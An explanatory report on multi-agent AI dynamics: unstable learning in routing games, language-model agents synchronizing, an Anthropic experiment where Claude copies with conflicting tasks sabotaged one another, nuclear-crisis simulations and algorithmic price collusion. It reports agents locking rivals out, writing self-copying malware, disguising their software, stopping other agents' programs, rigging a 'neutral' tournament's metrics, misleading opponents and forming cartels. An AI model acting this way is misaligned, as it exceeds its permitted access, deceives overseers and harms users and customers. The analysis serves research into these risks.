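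*α*/*β* > √(*e*(*p* − 1)), where *e* ≈ 2.718

The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. A hundred players therefore have to forget roughly ten times as fast as two players, or react much less strongly to what they remember. Below the threshold, players with conflicting interests usually behave chaotically, while players whose interests align settle on one of many possible equilibria.

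Sanders and colleagues could simulate games with at most five players and four actions each, and their formula matched those simulations only roughly. Random payoffs also leave out the structure of real situations. In the two-road game, for instance, a larger group is less stable only because each driver adds delay. If the city widened the roads in proportion to the total number of drivers, so that travel time depended only on the share of drivers on each road, *a* would stay the same for any group size.

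Phase transitions can also occur when agents change how much they explore, meaning how often they try options that look worse. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analysed a rule in which a number *δ* sets the amount of exploration. Suppose the members of a team work in random pairs. A pair earns 2 points if both use file format A, 1 if both use B and nothing if they differ. If *x* is the share using A, the rule comes to rest where

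*x* = 1/(1 + exp((1 − 3*x*)/*δ*))

If most of the team starts with B, about 11% use A at *δ* = 0.32. At *δ* = 0.33, the equilibrium in which most use B no longer exists, and almost everyone ends up using A. Lowering exploration afterwards does not return the team to B, so the outcome depends on the team's history as well as the current setting.

More exploration helps in this example, but Leonardos and Piliouras prove that it can also make every agent worse off, by any factor, depending on the game. They also prove that their learning rule always settles in a class of games that includes the two-road game. Chotibut and colleagues can still find chaos on the same roads because their drivers take one large step a day, while Leonardos and Piliouras's agents adjust continuously.

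### Language models on two roads

Simple learning rules can also fail to settle outside pure theory. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which multiplicative weights failed to settle and did worse than a naive greedy strategy. Hammond and colleagues describe automated bidders in auctions that reward truthful bids. The bidders' learning could be unstable, so their bids did not converge to what the items were worth to them.

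Language-model agents differ from the agents in the routing game because they usually read a record of past events and reason about it instead of updating weights. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no cases of chaos in frontier AI systems. Experiments since then have found cycles and groups that get stuck far from equilibrium.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own last five trips and, in three of the four versions of the experiment, a daily message.

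| Daily message | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all switched roads every round |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Swung less widely |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed near an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

Without a message, the agents fell into the same kind of two-day cycle as drivers with a large *a*. With the warning, they instead stayed where they were because they expected the others to switch. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. None of the ten groups had escaped the imbalance after 100 rounds.

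For comparison, Ezaki and colleagues simulated drivers that used a standard learning rule. Reports of yesterday's travel times made these drivers swing more widely between routes, but had the opposite effect on the GPT agents. A threshold such as *a* = 8 therefore can't be assumed to apply to language models.

The warning also lengthened trips for other models, but by less. Trips took about 3 minutes longer for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes longer for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither got stuck. GPT-5.4-mini no longer got stuck when it reasoned before answering. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck with the tip alone.

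Human groups averaged about 62 minutes whether they received the travel times or the warning. Some people consistently followed the reports and others consistently did the opposite, which may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents that had all received the warning, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80.

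Some language-model groups do settle. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents all chose the same road on the first day but reached equal travel times within 20 days. Some switched to the other road while the rest kept to the first out of habit, so the group avoided having too many agents switch at once.

Information about the group's recent behaviour can cause agents to move together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna sent jobs to two servers, a larger one that could process six jobs per round and a smaller one that could process two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, the same pattern occurred in all 12 groups. All 16 agents tried the larger server, the ten it rejected moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting went back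 to the larger one. Without these counts, the rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

Even the format of the information can affect whether agents synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. When the agents influenced one another strongly, Claude agents synchronized with histograms but not with numerical summaries.

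*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) claims more broadly that more sophisticated agents overload a shared resource more often when it has room for fewer than about half of them. The evidence is weak because the agents ran on tiny models such as GPT-2, and the simple baseline that beat them chose at random with odds set to match the resource's capacity, which the language-model agents were never told.

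### Slower and staggered updates

Lowering the learning rate reduces *a*. With 1,000 drivers on identical roads, the traffic settles if a cut is less than about 0.8% per second. But a group that learns slowly takes longer to respond when a road closes.

Developers often shrink the learning rate over time, so that agents react quickly at first and settle later. Chotibut and colleagues warn that this doesn't easily solve the problem, because a large group can spend an impractically long time in the unstable phase. If the learning rate on day *n* is proportional to 1/√*n* and the population grows in proportion to √*n*, the two effects cancel and the traffic can remain chaotic forever.

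Staggering leaves the learning rate alone but lets only some drivers update each day. If a random share *s* of them does so, the slope at equilibrium becomes

1 − *s* × *ab*(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 10 and identical roads, the traffic settles if fewer than 80% of drivers update each day. It settles fastest near 40%, where the slope is zero. If only 4% update, the slope is 0.9, and an imbalance takes about 22 days to shrink by 90%. In the extreme case, drivers update one at a time, and each moves to whichever road is faster at that moment. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) notes that this process always reaches an equilibrium in routing games of this kind.

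Staggering would probably also help language models that switch in unison, though Ezaki and colleagues did not test this. Without a message, about 96% of the GPT agents chose the road that had been less crowded the day before. If only a random tenth of them reconsidered each day and behaved the same way, each road's share would alternate between about 48% and 52%, and the average trip would take just over 60 minutes.

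They did test another way to stop agents from moving together, by giving each a different random number without saying what it was for. With nine jobs waiting and room for eight, GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers, 6 with no number and 5.1 when they all got the same number. Different numbers also helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but made little or no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which almost always chose the same server.

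Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might have to require staggered updates in the most important systems, or limit the size and frequency of updates. Separate companies might not stagger updates voluntarily, because each would gain by moving its own agents to the empty road first while traffic is still swinging between roads.

Staggering would not move the agents that the warning had kept on one road, because those that reconsidered would still decide to stay. Replacing the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times worked better. When Ezaki and colleagues did this, nearly all the agents first switched to the other road, but within a few rounds the average trip had dropped from 92 minutes to around 70.

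## Conflict: three agents with incompatible instructions for one program

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents deliberately tried to stop one another. Three copies of one Claude model each had a computer, and a fourth computer held server software written in Python. Anthropic told one copy to move the software to Rust, another to Go, and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

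At most one of the three agents could succeed. An agent that installed its own version on the shared computer had to replace whatever another agent had put there.

### From interference to sabotage

Each agent found that something was interfering with its work for no apparent reason. The interference could have been caused by a colleague following a different instruction, but agents of every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage that of the others. An agent that fought to restore its version gave its rivals the same reason for suspicion.

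The sabotage became more aggressive over time. Agents stopped one another's programs, shut rivals out of their accounts and disguised their own software as something harmless or as a rival's work. Some wrote self-copying malware. Agents sometimes hesitated first. A Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the others' access could harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless contest that would leave the software unusable.

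Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to go on.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to settle the matter.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, ended by force or never settled. Each of the two left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled most of their conflicts within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce.

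In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They removed their hostile software, left written apologies, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly" while its peers had acted with integrity.

These figures can't show how often such conflicts happen in ordinary use. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks deliberately and gave the agents full control of the shared machine, a combination that is rare in practice. In addition, all the agents were Claude models.

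Still, a similar conflict has happened by accident. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes agents that were solving maths problems when a fault put some of them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many of them stopped the other agents' programs and disguised their own so that they wouldn't be stopped too. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words and shutting them down. The agents' instructions did not contradict each other, so sharing resources without knowing about one another was apparently enough to cause the conflict. Anthropic found no other such case in its monitoring, which covered most of the company's internal use of the model.

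### What each risk factor contributed

Information asymmetry explains the first misreading. Each agent knew only its own instruction, so it had to guess why its work kept failing. In Fearon's account of war, states have reasons to misrepresent what they know. These agents would have lost little by announcing their instructions, but at first they didn't know the other agents existed.

The agents' similarity probably made the conflict worse. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so all three were likely to suspect sabotage and retaliate. If one agent had been a different model, it might have asked a question first, though Anthropic reports no episodes with mixed models. The escalation is an example of destabilising dynamics, because each agent's defence looked like an attack to the others and provoked further retaliation.

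Showing that these factors compounded in the strict sense is harder, because it would require further versions of the experiment, such as one in which the agents knew about one another from the start and one in which they could not retaliate.

Anthropic did not test selection pressure either, so any effect it has through training is conjecture. The Cooperative AI Foundation suspects that more aggressive reinforcement learning could make agents overeager, so that smaller and smaller mistakes in their instructions lead to conflict, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate. It also suggests that agents trained to resist exploitation may be less willing to give up their current goal. The differences between Claude models don't settle this, because the models differ in much more than how competitive their training was.

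### Richardson's model of an arms race

Between the world wars, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote down equations for an arms race between two countries. They also fit two agents that obstruct each other. Let *x* and *y* be the effort that each puts into obstruction:

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

The number *k* is how strongly an agent reacts to the other's hostility, and *a* is how strongly it restrains itself. For a country, restraint comes largely from the cost of weapons. For an agent, it could come from scruples or from the work it neglects while fighting. Richardson's *g* is a standing grievance, which exists even if the other side is peaceful. Here the grievance is the incompatible instructions.

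If both agents put in the same effort, the two equations become one:

rate of change of *x* = (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*

The effort levels off at *g*/(*a* − *k*) when *k* is smaller than *a*, and grows without limit when *k* is larger. The following figures use *a* = 1 and *g* = 1, and both agents start from zero.

| Effort at time | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
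| *k* = 1.2 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 31.9 | 268 |

With *k* = 0.8, the conflict settles at 5, five times the level it would reach if the agents ignored each other's hostility (*k* = 0). With *k* = 1.2, it never settles. The two conflicts look almost the same at time 1, so someone who saw only the first exchanges could not tell which one would keep escalating.

Anthropic's experiment had three agents. If each reacts to both of its rivals as strongly as it would to a single one, the equation becomes

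rate of change of *x* = (2*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*

With three agents, *k* has to be below 0.5 for the conflict to settle. At *k* = 0.8, two agents would reach a tense balance, but three escalate.

The model shows why similar agents can end up behaving very differently, but nobody has fitted it to this experiment. Estimating *k* and *a* would require data on how the amount of sabotage changed from hour to hour, which Anthropic doesn't report. The equations also let hostility grow forever, whereas a lockout ends a conflict at once because the loser can no longer react. And they keep *k* fixed, although an agent that discovers its rival meant no harm will react less from then on.

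### Ways to stop the escalation

Some interventions make the agents react less strongly or show more restraint. Others address the ignorance that started the conflict or the contradiction in the instructions.

| Intervention | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Agents can't disable one another's accounts or programs | Lowers *k*, because an agent has fewer ways to retaliate |
| An agent can replace the running software only once an hour | Lowers *k*, because an agent retaliates more slowly |
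| An agent must stop and ask a person after losing its work twice | Raises *a* |
| Each agent learns who else is at work and what they have to do | Supplies the missing information, which should also lower *k* |
| One person chooses the language before anyone starts | Removes *g* |

Anthropic reports no tests of these measures. In the model, information alone does not end the conflict. Even if agents that understand the situation stop reacting to each other (*k* = 0), each still puts an effort of 1 into getting its own way, because the software can't be in three languages at once and somebody has to choose one. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the agents would have had nothing to fight over if a coordinator with real authority over them had chosen one language beforehand. A title such as "CEO" in an agent's instructions would not be enough.

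One patient agent can sometimes keep a conflict from escalating. If the two agents differ, the conflict settles when the product of their reactions (*k*) is smaller than the product of their restraints (*a*). With *a* = 1 for both, an agent with *k* = 1.2 escalates against its own copy. Against an agent with *k* = 0.8, the product of the reactions is 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, so the conflict settles, but at a high level of hostility. An agent that gives way entirely always stops the escalation, but the other agent then wins, as in the episodes that ended in passivity.

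There is some evidence that letting agents exchange messages helps. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of four models play a game in which each agent either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. The outcomes rank as in the prisoner's dilemma, where attacking counts as defecting. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 80 times, with at most ten rounds per run.

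| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with messages | 42.5% |
| The same as the first, with three agents | 81.3% |
| The same as the first, but the agents know there are ten rounds | 100% |

A third agent made war more likely, as it does in Richardson's model, but probably for a different reason. Most of these wars started too early to have resulted from a spiral of reactions. With three agents, war began after an average of half a round of peace, which suggests that agents attacked first because they feared being attacked.

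In the version with messages, the average war came after only 0.03 rounds of peace, so nearly every war began in the first round. Agents could read their rivals' messages only from the second round on, so the content of the messages can't explain most of the drop from 65% to 42.5%. Knowing that they would be able to talk must have made the agents less likely to attack. The wars that remained were more often one-sided, which means that an agent that held back in the hope of talking was sometimes attacked.

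If this carries over to shared software, it could help to tell agents at the start that others may be at work and how to reach them. But a known deadline could do harm. Nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so each agent expects one then. Restraint in the round before therefore has no benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Stronger models that fought before they made peace

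The share of truces suggests steady progress from older models to Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict productively. In some runs, an agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Such runs appear as truces in the chart of outcomes, so the 98% truce rate for Mythos 5 doesn't show how many of its episodes included a lockout.

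Whether a lockout matters depends on what happens while it lasts. The losers can wait in a test, but in a company they might be in the middle of repairing something that customers use, and they would depend on the winner to lift the lockout. An evaluation that reported the worst act in each episode alongside the final outcome would rate these models lower than one that reported only the share of episodes ending in a truce.

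Skill at carrying out a plan can also make a conflict worse. An agent that is more skilled with computers can lock out a rival faster, which in Richardson's terms gives it a higher *k* even if it is no more hostile than a weaker agent. Anthropic concludes that models more capable in execution are not necessarily better coordinated. It suspects that coordination depends instead on whether a model considers how others will react and whether it stops and defers to a person when it should. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which behaved worst, repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. The Mythos models seem to have considered those goals eventually, but often after they had already used force.

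### Whether a truce counts as success

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by agreeing to a tournament that would compare how well the software performed in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others while favouring Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gracefully gave up the tasks their users had set them.

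*The Agents Called a Truce* treats this as a failure of delegation, because the agents made a deal that dropped the instructions of two of the three users. The paper is right that the users should decide, but the number of disappointed users is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. The instructions contradicted one another, so at least two users would have been disappointed however the conflict ended. A lockout would also have disappointed them, and it would have done more damage.

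The stronger objection is that the agents settled a question the users should have decided. The users may have cared about something other than speed. One of them might have wanted Go because the company's programmers know it, which a performance test doesn't measure. The contest was also less fair than it looked, because one of the agents had helped choose the measures with the aim of winning.

Agents that call a truce, undo the damage and ask what to do rightly leave the choice to a person. This takes some time and works only if somebody answers. Anthropic counts this kind of truce and the tournament as the same outcome and doesn't report how often each occurred. A high rate of truces is therefore good evidence that the agents stopped fighting, but much weaker evidence that they served their users.

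### Models that never conceded in a nuclear crisis

The Go and TypeScript agents gave in after losing a contest, but older models never gave in during a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

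Here too, each reaction tended to provoke the next. Payne looked at 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and alerts as well as the use of weapons, and found that the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them.

Payne also built in an information asymmetry. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had acted knew this was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. An agent could have tried to explain, as the Claude agents did in their written apologies, but some of Payne's models instead saw an advantage in the misunderstanding. One Claude agent reasoned that its accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, since the opponent might take both for part of one plan. In two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe but still extreme action, and an accident escalated it.

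These models also used signals to mislead, so being able to send them did not make the models peaceful. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but in the middle range of escalation, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Messages can supply missing information only if the other side has reason to believe them, and these opponents had less and less reason to.

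Much of the contrast with the truces comes from the different situations. Payne's models played heads of state in scenarios where backing down could cost them allies or their regime, and every game ended with a winner. The models had no person to turn to and no neutral test to settle the dispute. Anthropic's agents had nothing at stake beyond their instructions, and they could end the conflict by finding out why it had started. The two experiments also used different models, so they can't show how Mythos 5 would behave in Payne's crises.

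Deadlines had a large effect on one of Payne's models, much as they did in Chupilkin's game. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games. With one, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other details of the scenarios, and the number of games is small. But a test without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look like the safest of the three models.

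## Collusion: pricing agents that keep prices high

Fear of retaliation can also make agents cooperate, and when the agents are sellers, their customers pay higher prices. Some agents in Vending-Bench Arena formed cartels by email. But sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages, as long as each sees what the others charge and expects that undercutting them would start a price war.

### Why the threat of a price war works

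Suppose three sellers each pay $10 a unit for the same product. Every round, 90 customers buy one unit each from the cheapest seller, if its price is $16 or less. Sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. If there is only one round, the price ends up at about $10, because at any higher price a seller could take all the customers by charging a cent less. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

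If the sellers meet in every round, they can all charge $16 and earn 30 × $6 = $180 each, and drop to $10 for good as soon as anyone undercuts. A seller that charges $15.99 then earns almost $540 once and nothing afterwards. Let *δ* be what a dollar of next round's profit is worth to a seller today. Staying at $16 pays if

180 + 180*δ* + 180*δ*² + … = 180/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 540, so *δ* ≥ 2/3

With *n* sellers, undercutting multiplies a seller's profit by *n* for one round, so the condition becomes

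1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *n*, so *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two sellers must each value next round's profit at no less than half of today's, and eight sellers at no less than 7/8.

This assumes that everyone notices a price cut at once. Sellers that can't see one another's prices may mistake a rival's cut for a slow week. If they discover it with a probability *q* in each round, and carry on as before until they do, the condition is

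*δ* ≥ (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + *q*)

| Lowest *δ* that sustains the high price | Cut always noticed | Noticed half the time | Noticed one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sellers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 3 sellers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 8 sellers | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

More information helps a buyer and a seller make a deal, as the certificates for used cars did, but between sellers it makes collusion easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) concludes that collusion is harder when sellers have unequal access to market data, since a seller that can't reliably detect a price cut can't credibly threaten to punish it.

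Software that changes prices every day meets the condition easily. If a company values next year's profit at 95% of this year's, it values tomorrow's profit at about 99.99% of today's. But meeting the condition means only that a high price can last. Charging $10 in every round is also an equilibrium, and sellers that can't talk still need a way to reach a higher price.

### Programs that learned to punish

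Simple programs can do this by trial and error, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed with a method called Q-learning. In each round, two programs chose among 15 prices. Each kept a table of how much long-run profit it expected from every price, given what both had charged in the round before. The table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and after each round the program updated one of them:

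new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

In the main experiment, *α* was 0.15 and *δ* was 0.95. The programs at first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about the market and could not communicate.

On average, the pricing agents' profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. With three sellers this fell to 64%, and with four to 56%. Calvano and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which people often colluded without talking when there were two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more. Some later experiments found more collusion among people.

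High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both programs had been charging 1.78, with a cost of 1, the other program then cut its own price by about 13%, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut made the first program worse off in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4% of its long-run profit.

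The programs also competed when they could not collude or had no reason to. Without memory of past prices, they could not punish a price cut, and most of the extra profit disappeared. When they gave little weight to future profits (*δ* = 0.35), the 85% figure fell to 16%, and the coarse choice of prices could account for most of that 16%.

### German petrol stations

Real markets offer less evidence, since companies rarely reveal what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and the weather, as two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in *Algorithmic Pricing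 and Competition*. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these behaviours changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

In a 2020 working paper by Assad, an early version of the study, margins rose by 28% in two-station markets when both stations adopted the software and did not change when only one did. A margin is what a station keeps after paying for the fuel, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage. Clark and Ershov report a later estimate of almost 40% for markets where all two or three stations adopted. In the published version, margins in such markets also rose only if every station adopted.

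Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped those stations too, so the increase elsewhere probably came from weaker competition. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

### Language models as sellers

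Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds and could leave notes for itself. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and didn't know that its rival was a computer. They ran 21 simulations of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other included the fact that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales.

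Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets of instructions. They were much higher with the instructions that emphasised profitability, and the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When asked, the agents with these instructions answered that a lower price brings more sales, so the difference did not come from missing knowledge.

To test whether the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid price wars. In 3,024 tests, the agents raised their prices by an average of about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount.

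In practice, the agents punished price cuts only mildly. When its rival's price was $1 lower, an agent told to protect profitability charged about 10 cents less in the next round. If the rival's price stayed low, the agent's total reduction would reach only about 20 cents. These are averages over ordinary price changes, and a drastic cut might provoke a larger response. But a patient rival might well have profited from undercutting such an agent, so prices may have stayed high more because the models priced cautiously than because the threat of punishment made price cuts unprofitable.

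In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game. The agents all had the same wholesale cost of 10, and each maximised its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Without the private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

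The agreements are clear evidence of an intention to collude, though an agent can break an agreement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Arena. The matched prices are harder to interpret, because competing sellers with the same cost would also end up with matching prices, just above 10. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but doesn't report how high the prices were or how many times it ran the game.

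Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them, as language models that sold several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

### Which objections survive

Assad and colleagues couldn't see which petrol stations used the software, so they inferred it from changes in pricing habits, which may have other causes, such as a new manager. If the resulting errors are random, they tend to hide a real effect, not create one. They also don't explain why margins rose only where every station seemed to have adopted the software, so they cast more doubt on the size of the increase than on this pattern. Stations that chose the software might have been heading for higher margins anyway, but the study allows for this by predicting each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software.

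Learning time is a serious problem for Q-learning. At typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if a round lasts five minutes. They began raising prices much earlier, and companies could train them in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit figure dropped from 85% to about 20% before recovering over thousands of rounds. This problem is largely absent for language models, which need no further training and reached high prices within 300 rounds.

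Results vary with instructions and market design. Two sentences in a prompt changed prices considerably, so nobody can predict from these experiments what a given company's agent will charge. Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, with fluctuating demand and with sellers that used different agents, but their market was still simple, with a fixed time horizon. Airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that this use is too recent to have produced much public data.

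### How the four factors hold prices up

Sellers can see one another's prices, which makes collusion possible. Buyers and regulators can't see the strategies behind those prices, and this information asymmetry hides the collusion. German law requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, and Clark and Ershov warn that such rules also let pricing software monitor every competitor perfectly.

Similar models might settle on a common price more easily, because copies tend to make the same choice. They can also raise prices without any threat of retaliation. Suppose a petrol station loses 10% of its customers when it alone charges a cent more, but only 1% when its neighbour does the same. If both run the same software and test higher prices on the same days, each will record only the 1% loss and estimate that a one-cent increase drives away few customers. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier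 work on such "collusion by mistake", in which programs ignore competitors and underestimate how strongly customers react to prices.

However, the evidence that similarity between agents matters for collusion is weak. Calvano and colleagues' programs shared a design but still had to learn to cooperate with each new partner, and language-model sellers colluded even when they differed from each other. No one knows whether neighbouring petrol stations used the same software.

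Selection favours collusion if companies keep whichever software earns most. In the two-station markets, a station whose neighbour had already adopted the software had a clear reason to adopt it too, but the first to adopt had much less to gain. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes selection among instructions. Two sellers shared a set of instructions that started empty, and revising it repeatedly after trials in several markets led to stable collusion. Separate companies that each tested instructions against a fixed rival might instead find that undercutting the rival is profitable.

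Unlike in the flash crash or the booksellers' loop, the agents' reactions to one another stabilise prices here, but at a level that is bad for customers. A price cut sets off further cuts, and then the programs raise their prices back to the old level. A monitor that looks only for sudden price swings would find little wrong with such a market.

Calvano and colleagues' results also suggest that the causes reinforce one another. Pricing programs earned little extra profit if they remembered rivals' prices but had little concern for the future, or if they had concern for the future but no memory. Programs with both earned most of a monopolist's profit. This is close to compounding in the strict sense, although concern for the future is not one of the four risk factors, and a program without a memory lacks both information about rivals' past prices and the ability to react to them.

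### Pricing software in court

According to Clark and Ershov, competition law already covers companies that agree to fix prices and use software to do it. In most countries, it does not cover companies that each adopt pricing software independently, even if the programs then learn to keep prices high. Courts look for communication between competitors, partly because collusion is hard to prove from prices alone.

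The largest legal dispute so far concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents, discounts and vacancies, that the software used competing landlords' data to recommend higher rents, and that RealPage pushed landlords to accept the recommendations automatically.

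In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and the companies they had sued, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Other cases continue. RealPage argued that its settlement with the federal government had also resolved several states' claims, which the states disputed, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Around the start of October, the court refused to dismiss the states' lawsuit. The District of Columbia's separate case was due for trial in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

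These cases offer little guidance on agents that collude by themselves. The renters' case ended in settlements, which don't establish that anyone broke the law, and the claims rest on landlords sharing confidential data through one company. By contrast, the sellers in Calvano's and Fish's experiments used only prices that anyone in the market could see. Collusion by Anthropic's agents with a private channel might be easier to prosecute, since they left a written agreement, but a court would have to decide whether that agreement binds companies that knew nothing about it.

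Natalie Harsdorf, the head of Austria's competition authority, says that monitoring competition becomes more important as people depend more on AI, according to a December news report (trend, *Neue Gefahr*, 2026).

### Remedies

The remedy that courts and regulators have used most directly is to stop sellers from sharing confidential data. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' non-public data to set rents. That remedy doesn't help when sellers can see each other's prices on a public website, and hiding those prices would make it harder for customers to find the cheapest seller. Closing private channels has a similar weakness, since in Anthropic's game it removed the explicit agreements but not the matching prices.

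Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities test a company's software in a simulation of its market. Clark and Ershov would have authorities run the test before the company may use the software, and flag programs that punish price cuts. The test has to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, because an honest seller also lowers its price when a rival does. One sign of punishment is a further drop in prices after a small cut. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, both programs made such further cuts before raising their prices again, which fits punishment but not a simple return to the old price. The test would miss collusion by mistake, because it involves no punishment.

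Language models are harder to test because the result depends on the company's exact instructions and on the notes the agent has written for itself. Testers can't rely on asking the model how it would behave. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no. Testers could instead restart an agent from many points in its history and see how it reacts to a rival's price cut.

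Better instructions might help somewhat. Telling agents about the benefits of undercutting lowered their prices but left them above the competitive level. Banning harmful phrases from instructions seems unlikely to work, since telling agents only to protect their user's profit led to near-monopoly profits.

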